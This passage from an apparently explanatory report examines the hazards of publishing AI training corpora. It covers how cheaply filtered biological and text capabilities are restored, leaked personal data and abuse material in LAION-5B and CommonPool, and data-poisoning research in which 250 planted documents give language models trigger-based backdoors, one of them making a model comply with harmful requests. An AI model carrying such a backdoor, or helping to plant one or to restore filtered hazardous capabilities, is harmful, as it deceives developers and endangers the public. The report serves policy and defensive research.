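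Someone who identifies the removed documents does not necessarily have a good training set. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, the blocklist removed about 35 million pretraining documents, most of them probably harmless. At its most lenient setting, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents, about one-ninth as many as the blocklist. If the 35 million documents were of average length, they would contain about 42 billion tokens, and training on them once would cost roughly $4,800. That is a hundred times the cost of training on the expert selection, but a small team could still easily afford it.

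A more precise filter lets the developer keep more useful text, but publishing the filter also reveals more, because it picks out a smaller and more relevant set of documents. EleutherAI's collection does not list the trained classifier, the more precise part of the Deep Ignorance filter.

Restoring everything that a filter removed would also have limited value, because the model would probably know at most about as much as if the developer had never filtered the corpus. For the Deep Ignorance models, that means answering 43 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Restoring the filtered text could give a much larger model far more knowledge.

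The risk added by releasing a corpus depends on where the text came from. If it came from a public corpus such as DCLM, an attacker could already have searched it there, and another copy changes almost nothing. Publishing the filter adds more risk, because it contains some of the expert judgement that an attacker would otherwise have to pay for. A list of documents hand-picked by experts would add more still, and people must register before they can download the one from WMDP. The risk would be greatest if a developer released hazardous text that was not otherwise public, such as licensed archives or material written for the training run.

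Rathi and Radford used a finer filter that replaced each medical token with a marker. A corpus published in that form would show exactly where the removed passages had been, and readers could look up the missing text in the original web pages if those were still available.

DETER makes full openness even harder because it trains the model on some of the documents that were filtered out. With ordinary filtering, a developer can withhold those documents and still publish everything the model learned from. Glarou and Jaggi trained on the removed documents that their classifier had rated as most medical. A developer that applied DETER to a dangerous subject and wanted others to be able to repeat the run exactly would have to publish the documents it considered most relevant to that subject.

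### Supplying the text in the prompt

A filtered model can also use hazardous text in its prompt, without further training. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP-Bio papers and had another model write a multiple-choice question about each. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

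Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made the model much worse at using the abstracts, because circuit breaking disrupts its processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. But fine-tuning can remove circuit breaking, and no combination of safeguards the team tested withstood fine-tuning and text in the prompt when both were used together.

An attacker who can't train models could still use a published corpus by connecting a filtered model to a search tool and having it look up the text that was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model would add little, because a person who can search for the text can also read it.

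The test by O'Brien and colleagues fits this reply well, because they asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A person could have answered them without the model's help, so the test provides little evidence about harder cases. A beginner might not understand a public technical paper, and might need a model to explain it, connect it with other papers or work out why a procedure failed. A filtered model would probably be worse at this than an unfiltered one because it would lack the background knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much worse.

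The reply may also weaken as models improve. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples in the prompt, or from the few documents that slip through a filter. They still think filtering would be useful in that case, because the model would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give a monitoring system more chances to notice. This benefit applies only to hosted models.

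### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering works better for some kinds of harm than others. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the research so far that removing an entire field of science or engineering can produce a fairly durable safeguard, but that removing toxic text or documents on a very narrow scientific topic does not seem to.

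Two earlier research groups filtered toxic and other harmful text out of their training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. The groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues found that one group's filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than its unfiltered ones.

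O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this explanation holds for tendencies but not for precise knowledge. A model can produce insults from ordinary words that appear throughout its training data, so no particular set of documents is essential. But a technical fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model trained on none of them will have difficulty producing it.

Rathi and Radford's results support this distinction. They taught their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed learned the task badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model had an easy task, because it only had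 to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder, since a toxic sentence can consist entirely of familiar words.

The same distinction affects what a developer can safely publish. Publishing the toxic text that was filtered out would help an attacker little, because a few examples from any source would be enough. Publishing the filtered technical documents would help an attacker more, for the same reason that removing them from training works.

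Filtering has not always worked well, even for technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found a form of data filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They suggest that success may depend on how developers filter, but say that comparisons are difficult because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it. One possible explanation for OpenAI's result is that a large model trained on a huge corpus can piece a subject together from the remaining text. Another is that OpenAI let the model browse the web in its biology tests, which would make what it had memorised matter less.

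In Anthropic's experiment, filtering lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on questions about harmful subjects from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent. This removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without significantly lowering its scores on standard tests. Because the model kept the other two-thirds, it is less safe to begin with than a more thoroughly filtered model would be, and an attacker has less reason to look for the missing documents.

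Hacking may be the hardest skill to filter out. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful skill that is closely tied to a useful one, as with offensive and defensive security. Removing everything about software flaws from the training data would also make a model worse at finding and fixing them. Few developers of coding models are likely to accept that, so publishing their data would usually not undo any filtering. For now, the protection that publishing data could weaken is mainly against misuse of biology.

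## Is the risk different for specialised biological models?

Specialised biological models learn directly from genetic and protein sequences, whereas language models learn biology from text. Some developers have filtered hazardous material out of the sequence data too. Many of these models take little computing power to train, and their abilities depend heavily on which sequences and laboratory measurements they were trained on. A lack of data is therefore more likely than a lack of computing power to stop someone from misusing them.

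### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* explains that models in the ESM family learn by filling in letters that the training software has hidden. Genome models learn similarly from DNA. Evo 2, for example, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word.

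A model trained on biological sequences learns which ones evolution tends to preserve. If the model rates a sequence as much less likely after a mutation, the mutation probably does some damage, so researchers can use the model to predict the effects of mutations it was never trained on. Some models also generate new sequences. Both abilities are useful for developing drugs and vaccines, but biosecurity researchers worry that they could also help someone predict or design a more dangerous virus.

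Specialised biological models can't refuse a request. As *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, they can't tell what a user intends, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, those outside controls no longer work, and the main protection left comes from what the developer kept out of the training data.

Biological models are harder to use than chatbots because the user has to choose the right tool, interpret the output and then do laboratory work. AI agents may make the first two steps easier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that, in tests, agents based on language models can already choose and operate several of these tools.

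### Why computing power is less of a barrier

The largest model in a recent study by Maiwald and colleagues has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 315 billion tokens. By the usual formula and the study's assumptions about chip speed and price, training it would cost about $19,000. A version with 650 million parameters would cost about $4,000, and many university laboratories could afford either.

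Some biological models are large. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that takes nearly twice as much computing as training a language model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all* (2025) says that the training took several months on more than 2,000 H100 chips. Few groups could repeat that, but the weights are public, so others don't need to.

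Rules based on computing power may miss risky biological models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether the computing power used to train such a tool is a good guide to its capability and risk. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, makes a similar point about chip export controls, since people can build many of these tools with modest hardware and open datasets.

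Data is harder to replace. A computer can learn chess by playing against itself because programmers know all the rules. Most of the rules that determine how a protein or virus behaves are unknown, so biological tools will probably continue to need large datasets, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Some of this data comes from experiments that are expensive to repeat.

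A published recipe could also matter more for specialised biological models than for large language models, because a biology group might have suitable data and enough money for a small training run but no machine-learning engineers.

### How many of the most concerning tools are open

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed AI-enabled biological tools for their Global Risk Index. They found 1,131 tools, from protein design software to systems that plan experiments, and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were rated "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up).

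According to Zakaria, more than 60 per cent of the Red tools, or at least eight of the 13, were open source. Ratings in the index depend on a tool's availability as well as its capabilities, so open tools are probably more likely to be rated Red. "Open source" also doesn't establish that a developer published the training data. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not list the tools it covers, so outsiders can't easily check.

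The index shows how difficult it would be to control the tools one by one. The 57 finalists came from 24 countries, and most had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building an observatory to keep the ratings up to date. It will publish summaries and give trusted government users more detailed assessments.

In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, the lead author of a later RAND report, expressed more concern about open-source tools and data, including those from universities, than about those of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Guerra said these companies already restrict access to many of their tools and much of their data. Guerra also said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

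### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a full pipeline release. The team published the model's weights, the training code and the filtered corpus, OpenGenome2, which contains more than 8.8 trillion letters of genetic sequence. They deliberately excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

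The exclusion had the intended effect. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results. On human and bacterial proteins, it was competitive with the best comparable models.

ESM3-open, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, has a similar gap. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says that the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

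Publishing OpenGenome2 probably does little to help someone fill the gap in Evo 2. The corpus doesn't contain the excluded genomes, and Brixi and colleagues named the category they excluded, so nobody needs to compare the corpus with its sources to find out what is missing. Many viral genomes have long been available in public databases that record which organism each sequence came from, so biologists have already done much of the sorting that an attacker might have to pay an expert to do with hazardous text.

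Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether training Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses would restore the capabilities it lacked. It only partly did. On one test of predicting the effects of mutations in a virus the model had not seen, its score rose from about 0.5, no better than guessing, to 0.59. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8. The model also became somewhat better at predicting unseen viral genomes, but the improvement was not clearly greater than in a control model trained on viruses that infect bacteria.

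The specialised tool's higher score matters for marginal risk because an attacker who wanted this ability would do better to use that tool than to modify Evo 2. But Black and colleagues tested only a few abilities, and did not test whether the altered model could design sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that a second team also found that Evo 2's filter took few resources to undo, and that what the model learned from related viruses carried over to the excluded viruses.

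Neither experiment shows how well Evo 2 would have performed if its developers had never filtered the data, so we cannot tell how much of the lost ability came back.

### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison by training filtered and unfiltered models themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained every model for the same number of steps.

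The team defined six nested sets of proteins. The widest covered all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms. The next covered only viral proteins, and the remaining four covered proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, viruses that infect humans, a list of pathogens of concern, and influenza A, in that order. The team used the first four sets as filters and all the viral groups for testing. The widest filter removed 4.8 per cent of the database entries, and the narrowest removed only 0.11 per cent. Because of the cost, the team trained the largest model with only the two widest filters.

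The models had to fill in hidden amino acids, rank mutations by their effects, and work out which distant parts of a protein touch each other when it folds. The team compared the mutation rankings with laboratory measurements.

Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in missing parts of viral proteins, and the loss grew with model size. It also made the two largest models clearly worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations. On this second task, increasing model size from the smallest to the largest improved the models trained without any viral proteins only about 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models, with a margin of error from 13 to 60 per cent. For non-viral proteins, the improvement was 99 per cent as large.

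The folding test gave a similar result. Filtering out viral data lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised it slightly on non-viral ones. The filtering therefore did almost no harm to the model's performance in other areas of biology.

Losses varied widely between viruses. Most of the average loss came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the unfiltered models had been strongest and so had the most ability to lose. This was also the only family in which the team could be confident that filtering had made the largest model worse on mutation effects.

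The team then trained the filtered models on viral proteins and measured how much compute they needed to match unfiltered models of the same size. The table converts those results into dollars, at $4 per H100-hour, and adds the estimated cost of training each model from scratch.

| Parameters | Training from scratch | Restoring the ability to fill in viral proteins | Restoring the ability to predict viral mutations |
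|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $900 | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $4,000 | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $19,000 | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Even in the most expensive case, restoring the lost ability cost less than half a per cent as much as training the model. The recovery also seems to have been genuine, because the recovered and unfiltered models were almost equally good at predicting viral mutations after the same additional training on laboratory measurements.

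Larger models cost more to restore, partly because they had lost more. They learned faster from each step of further training, but not fast enough to make up for the larger gap. On the task of filling in viral proteins, the share of the original training needed to restore a model also grew with its size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank with size in language models trained on text. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But it would have to rise more than a hundredfold to reach $10,000.

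The exact figures are tentative for several reasons. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. It used one model design and trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. Longer training would probably have increased the effect of filtering. The team also tried only one way of restoring the lost abilities, and other ways may need fewer resources.

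The tests also measure general skill with viral proteins, which is very different from the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects the two for this type of model. Even unfiltered, ESM-2 isn't especially good with viruses. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* compared 41 sets of measurements on viral proteins with 33 on cellular proteins and found that ESM-2 did worse on the viral ones. A newer model in the same family did worse still. Restoring a filtered model to the level of unfiltered ESM-2 therefore doesn't make it a capable design tool.

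Finally, the cost estimates leave out the work of finding suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public, but say it may not be reasonable for other kinds of data. For protein models, publishing the withheld sequences again would therefore save an attacker very little work.

Even so, the team did not release its original or fine-tuned weights, its filtered or withheld data, or its fine-tuning code, because it thought these could help someone misuse such models. The paper describes the methods in detail, so a skilled group could repeat the work, but it would have to write the code and assemble the data itself.

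### Controlling data by level of risk

If filtering can't protect an open model from people who have the data that was removed, one alternative is to restrict access to that data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for pathogen data, with stricter controls on data that is more likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

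| Level | Data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data linking viruses that could cause animal pandemics to traits such as the range of species they infect | Checks on users' identities, physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
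| BDL-3 | Data linking human viruses to traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment | Approval of each use, within a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced dangerous traits | Advance screening and the closest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data instead of downloading it, and staff check the results before releasing them. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from taking out the weights of models trained on it. A developer could then publish neither the weights nor the full pipeline of such a model. Evo 2 could still be released because its developers did not train it on the viral data.

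The proposal applies only to new data. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write precise rules. These rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls may be among the most effective ways to limit dangerous biological models, because computing power and code are now widely available, while biological data is still relatively expensive to produce and takes expertise. They add that such controls could make open releases safer. If outsiders can't get the data they would need to make a model dangerous, a developer has less reason to keep its weights secret.

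Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a framework for governing some biological data the way institutions already govern sensitive health records. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post high-risk data where people can download it anonymously.

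The experimental support is more limited. Maiwald and colleagues found that a data filter mostly affected the virus families it removed, which suggests that narrow controls could work without much harm to other research. Maiwald and Oliver Crook co-wrote both this paper and the data proposal, so the two are not fully independent. The experiment filtered sequences and protein data of the kind covered by BDL-1. It did not test the effect of withholding the laboratory measurements at the higher levels, where Bloomfield and colleagues expect the greatest risk.

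They acknowledge that their levels assume measurements of how viruses behave will be especially useful for building dangerous models, because behaviour is hard to predict from a genome alone. But some models already use only sequences to predict how well a virus will grow or spread. If models become good enough at this, the levels would need to change, and restricting new measurements would achieve less.

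### Objections to data controls

Much of the sequence data is already public, and the proposal would not restrict it. New controls would therefore come too late for the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied. Controls could be more useful for data that laboratories have not yet collected, especially large datasets linking mutations to a virus's behaviour. If a developer trained a model on unpublished data of that kind and then released the full pipeline, the training corpus could give outsiders data they could not get elsewhere.

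The National Academies consider it infeasible to remove only the data that enables harmful predictions while keeping related useful data, because it is hard to tell which parts of a dataset lead a model to a particular prediction. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data, which they expect to hinder research. They recommend that US agencies fund more public biological datasets for AI.

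Maiwald and colleagues found that removing all viral proteins barely reduced the models' performance on other proteins. This answers only part of the objection, because some of the most valuable uses of these models involve viruses. A vaccine developer who needs good predictions about viral proteins would lose them unless they could get quick, reliable access to the restricted data or an unfiltered model.

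Data that no level restricts may also be dangerous. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may contribute to advanced capabilities when a developer combines them. AI agents could also weaken the controls. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they may increasingly help users restore filtered abilities, or imitate restricted tools using public papers, datasets and software.

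Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that this exception would be hardest to use early in an outbreak, when researchers most need fast access to data. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells, and vaccine companies were choosing designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Data from some of those studies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, and an expert panel would have had to release it before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

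Controls that covered only existing threats would not solve this problem, because a new virus may belong to a restricted family. Automatically lifting the restrictions when health authorities report an unusual cluster of cases might be faster than using a panel. But it would also make the data public when it could help an attacker, and nobody could withdraw it after the outbreak.

Scientists also have professional reasons to publish everything. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, says it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software. Most still would not give similar credit for a model or tool released under managed access, and managed access also costs money to maintain. The same problem would probably affect restricted datasets. Many of the latest biological models come from universities,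 where researchers who joined a voluntary scheme would do extra work for less career credit.

A legal requirement would remove much of that disadvantage within one country, but not between countries. A laboratory elsewhere could publish the same kind of data, and a single public copy would defeat the controls. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme can work in the long run only if all countries with major biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

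## What hazards does a published corpus carry in itself?

Hazardous biological data does little harm until someone trains a model on it or uses it in a laboratory. Other material in a corpus can hurt people as soon as somebody finds it. An identity thief can use a passport scan without training anything, so the price of chips does not prevent this misuse. Documents that an attacker has planted in a corpus are a separate hazard, because they affect everyone who trains on it or uses the resulting models.

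### Abuse images behind the links in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that also supplies much of the training text for language models.

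In September 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory began checking the list for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel, who wrote the resulting report, told Tech Policy Press that an outside party had noticed suspicious content but could not get anyone to act. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and using automated classifiers to flag others. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse images. They reported the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

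404 Media reports that the study found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. The Stanford Internet Observatory warned that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central body hosts the images. Anyone who had downloaded the linked images might unknowingly have had illegal files on their servers.

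LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it checked the old list against more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study. It thinks many of the others no longer worked. Users must state their affiliation and agree to use the new version for research.

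LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit and says this figure refutes claims of a much larger number. But the limit covers only images that child-protection organisations or the Stanford team had already identified, because an image can be matched only if its fingerprint is on a list. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the Stanford team had scanned only LAION's data, so other public datasets might contain similar images.

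A cleaned list can also reveal what was removed, because anyone who still has the original can compare the two. Outsiders can identify filtered science text in the same way if they have the source corpus. Removing only the illegal links would have shown people where to find them, so LAION removed about 65 million links in all to keep the comparison from singling out the illegal ones.

### Personal documents and working passwords

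CommonPool, released in April 2023, is a similar list of 12.8 billion images with captions. People have downloaded it and its smaller subsets more than 2 million times. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1% of CommonPool in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, including some that belonged to children. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

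The team also counted résumés, discarding fakes and illegible images and then looking for an online profile that matched each remaining person. It confirmed 168, and from this estimated that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. The true number is probably higher, because the search would have missed many résumés in other languages and those of people with no public profile. Some résumés gave home addresses or disclosed disabilities, and some included details of other people, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children.

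CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by adding software that blurs faces by default. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and found 854 with human faces in which the curators' detector had found none. At that rate, at least 100 million images in CommonPool show unblurred faces. Most of the missed faces were very small, which would make the people hard to identify. Users can also turn the blurring off.

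A model's weights can reveal personal data too. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce personal information from its training data and recovered more than a thousand training images from image generators. These attacks take some skill and recover only what a model has memorised, whereas someone with the corpus can read all of it.

Web text has similar problems. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked credentials, scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 archive. The scan found 11,908 passwords and access keys that still worked, on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Nearly 1,500 were keys to Mailchimp, an email marketing service. Criminals could use these keys to send fraudulent emails in a real company's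 name.

Leon could scan only the public archive, so the article does not establish what was in DeepSeek's training data, despite its title. Many of the keys were in the underlying code of web pages. Developers of text corpora usually keep only the readable text, so a finished corpus probably contains far fewer working keys than the archive does.

Leaked credentials are also easier to deal with than other personal data, such as faces and dates of birth, because the service that issued a key can revoke it, making it useless in every copy of the archive. Truffle Security thought it impractical to contact around 12,000 website owners, so it worked with the issuing services, which revoked several thousand keys.

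None of these studies examined the text corpora behind Olmo 3 or Nemotron, so their figures are weak evidence of how much personal data a current full pipeline release contains. But both developers use large amounts of web text, and the failure of CommonPool's face blurring suggests that automated cleaning would leave some personal data in it.

### What a corpus adds to material that was already online

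Developers can reply that all this material was on the public web before they collected it. This is a good argument when the corpus merely repackages Common Crawl, because that archive and many earlier corpora made from it are public.

A published corpus can preserve material that is no longer openly available on the web. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their CommonPool sample in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the image links failed, though all had worked two years earlier. In about a fifth of those cases, the server refused access. CommonPool still contained the captions and other data about the missing images, and people who had downloaded the images earlier could still have them. About 50 million entries come from one site that now prompts visitors to log in.

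Deleting the original from the web is even less effective when the corpus is text, because the corpus contains the text itself, whereas LAION-5B and CommonPool contain only links to images. If someone takes down an old blog post about an illness, the published corpus still contains the full text.

A corpus also makes material easier to find. Legal scholars use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when information about them is public but scattered and hard to find. Collecting billions of pages in one place removes much of that protection. LAION once offered a tool for searching its images by description, partly so that people could find pictures of themselves and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues point out that people could also use the tool to gather information about others.

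A processed corpus is also easier to search because it is smaller. Truffle Security needed 20 powerful servers to scan the 400-terabyte archive. A processed corpus such as the Pile is hundreds of times smaller and fits on an ordinary external drive. Developers often divide a corpus by source or subject so that they can adjust the mixture, which also lets someone interested in one subject download only that part.

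Labels can make the search even easier. CommonPool comes with the coordinates of each detected face so that the download software can blur it. Anyone can use the same coordinates to cut out the faces. The software also extracts hidden data from the image files, such as where a photograph was taken. Hong and colleagues checked a subsample of these location tags and found that 28.6 per cent gave precise coordinates. About 6 per cent of the images with precise coordinates also had a person's full name in the hidden data. Any label that helps careful users exclude harmful material can also help malicious users select it.

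The "already public" reply also assumes that the people concerned chose to make the material public. CommonPool contained a military document showing someone's US social security number. Hong and colleagues traced it to a social media account in that person's name, but CommonPool had collected it from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed it. Someone also found their own medical records through LAION-5B, and a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible because LAION did not host them.

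The law only partly supports the reply. The European Union's data protection law covers personal data even when it is publicly accessible. California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, but a company that claims people published the information themselves needs a reasonable basis for believing so. Hong and colleagues argue that nobody can have such a basis for billions of automatically collected items, and they want state attorneys general to enforce this reading of the statutes. California's law applies only to businesses, so it may not cover an academic team that publishes a corpus, though it could cover a company that trains on one.

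### Finding and fixing the problems

LAION argues that an open dataset is safer in the long run because anyone can inspect it and help correct it. The case of LAION-5B partly supports this. The Stanford team could check the dataset because its list of links was public, and the authorities could use the links to find the images and work to have them removed from the web itself.

But the inspection came late. LAION-5B had been public for more than a year when the Stanford report appeared, and Hong and colleagues published their study more than two years after CommonPool was released. By then, people had made copies that the curators could not correct. LAION also complains that it learned of the Stanford findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or months.

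Closed developers collect material from the same web. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material in its training data in 2025. Amazon removed the items before training and reported them to NCMEC, but child-safety officials said the company had not explained where they came from, which could make it harder to find perpetrators and protect victims. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon accounted for the "vast majority" of the more than a million AI-related reports NCMEC received that year, and a child-safety organisation called Amazon's reports "inactionable".

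These numbers do not show that Amazon's data was worse than LAION's. NewsX reports that Amazon admits it tends to over-report, and that nearly all the items came from outside sources such as public web pages. Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form. A high count therefore does not mean that AI made the images, and counts from different companies may not measure the same thing.

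One clear advantage of Amazon's approach was that it never passed the material on to the public. But outsiders could not trace the sources or check how thoroughly Amazon had cleaned the data. They could do both with LAION-5B, but its list of image links was available for anyone to download. The Stanford team needed that list, but its work did not require everyone else to have it too.

Publishing the cleaning code also helps, because outsiders can see what a filter was supposed to catch and test whether it did. Casper and colleagues credit several open dataset projects with releasing their whole curation pipelines. An outside audit still takes time and money. Hong and colleagues had to check their findings by hand because the automatic tools raised too many false alarms, and they had the resources to examine only a thousandth of CommonPool.

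### How planted documents spread

Anyone can put pages on the web, and some end up in training data. An attacker can therefore publish pages designed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If those pages get into a shared corpus, every developer who trains on it receives them. The backdoor is hard to find by testing the model, because it stays hidden unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

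In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger corpora safer. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

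A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

Souly and colleagues cite research suggesting that an attacker could tamper with enough of Wikipedia to affect about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, the corpus Ai2 used for its first OLMo model. That is about 1,700 times the share in the experiment.

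The same pattern held when the team fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B. This time the planted examples taught it to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These results do not mean that 250 web pages could compromise a leading model. The pretraining experiments used simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might take many more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Their models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or twice that for some of the smaller ones, whereas Olmo 3 32B trained on about 170. If 250 documents were still enough for Olmo 3, they would make up less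 than a hundred-thousandth of a per cent of its pretraining text, but Souly and colleagues did not test this.

More training on clean text may also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues showed this with Pythia, an older family of fully open models from EleutherAI. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway checkpoint and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The backdoor weakened during at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, and how quickly it weakened varied with how the planted documents had been spread through the data.

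With Pythia's published code, checkpoints and optimizer states, the team did not have to pretrain that model from scratch. An attacker could similarly use a full pipeline release to rehearse an attack before trying it on the next version of the corpus. The attacker could also read the processing code to see what the filters let through, and search the published corpus to check whether pages planted earlier got in. Developers that release only weights give attackers none of this help, although their models are trained on data from the same web.

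A published corpus also helps defenders, because researchers who discover a set of planted pages can search the corpus for them and warn everyone who trained on it. If a dataset is a list of links, a website's owner can replace an image after the list is published. In 2023, following research on this kind of tampering, LAION computed fingerprints for the images in LAION-5B so that users could detect replacements. It later used the same fingerprints to find the links to abuse images without opening them.

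### When clean data strengthens planted data

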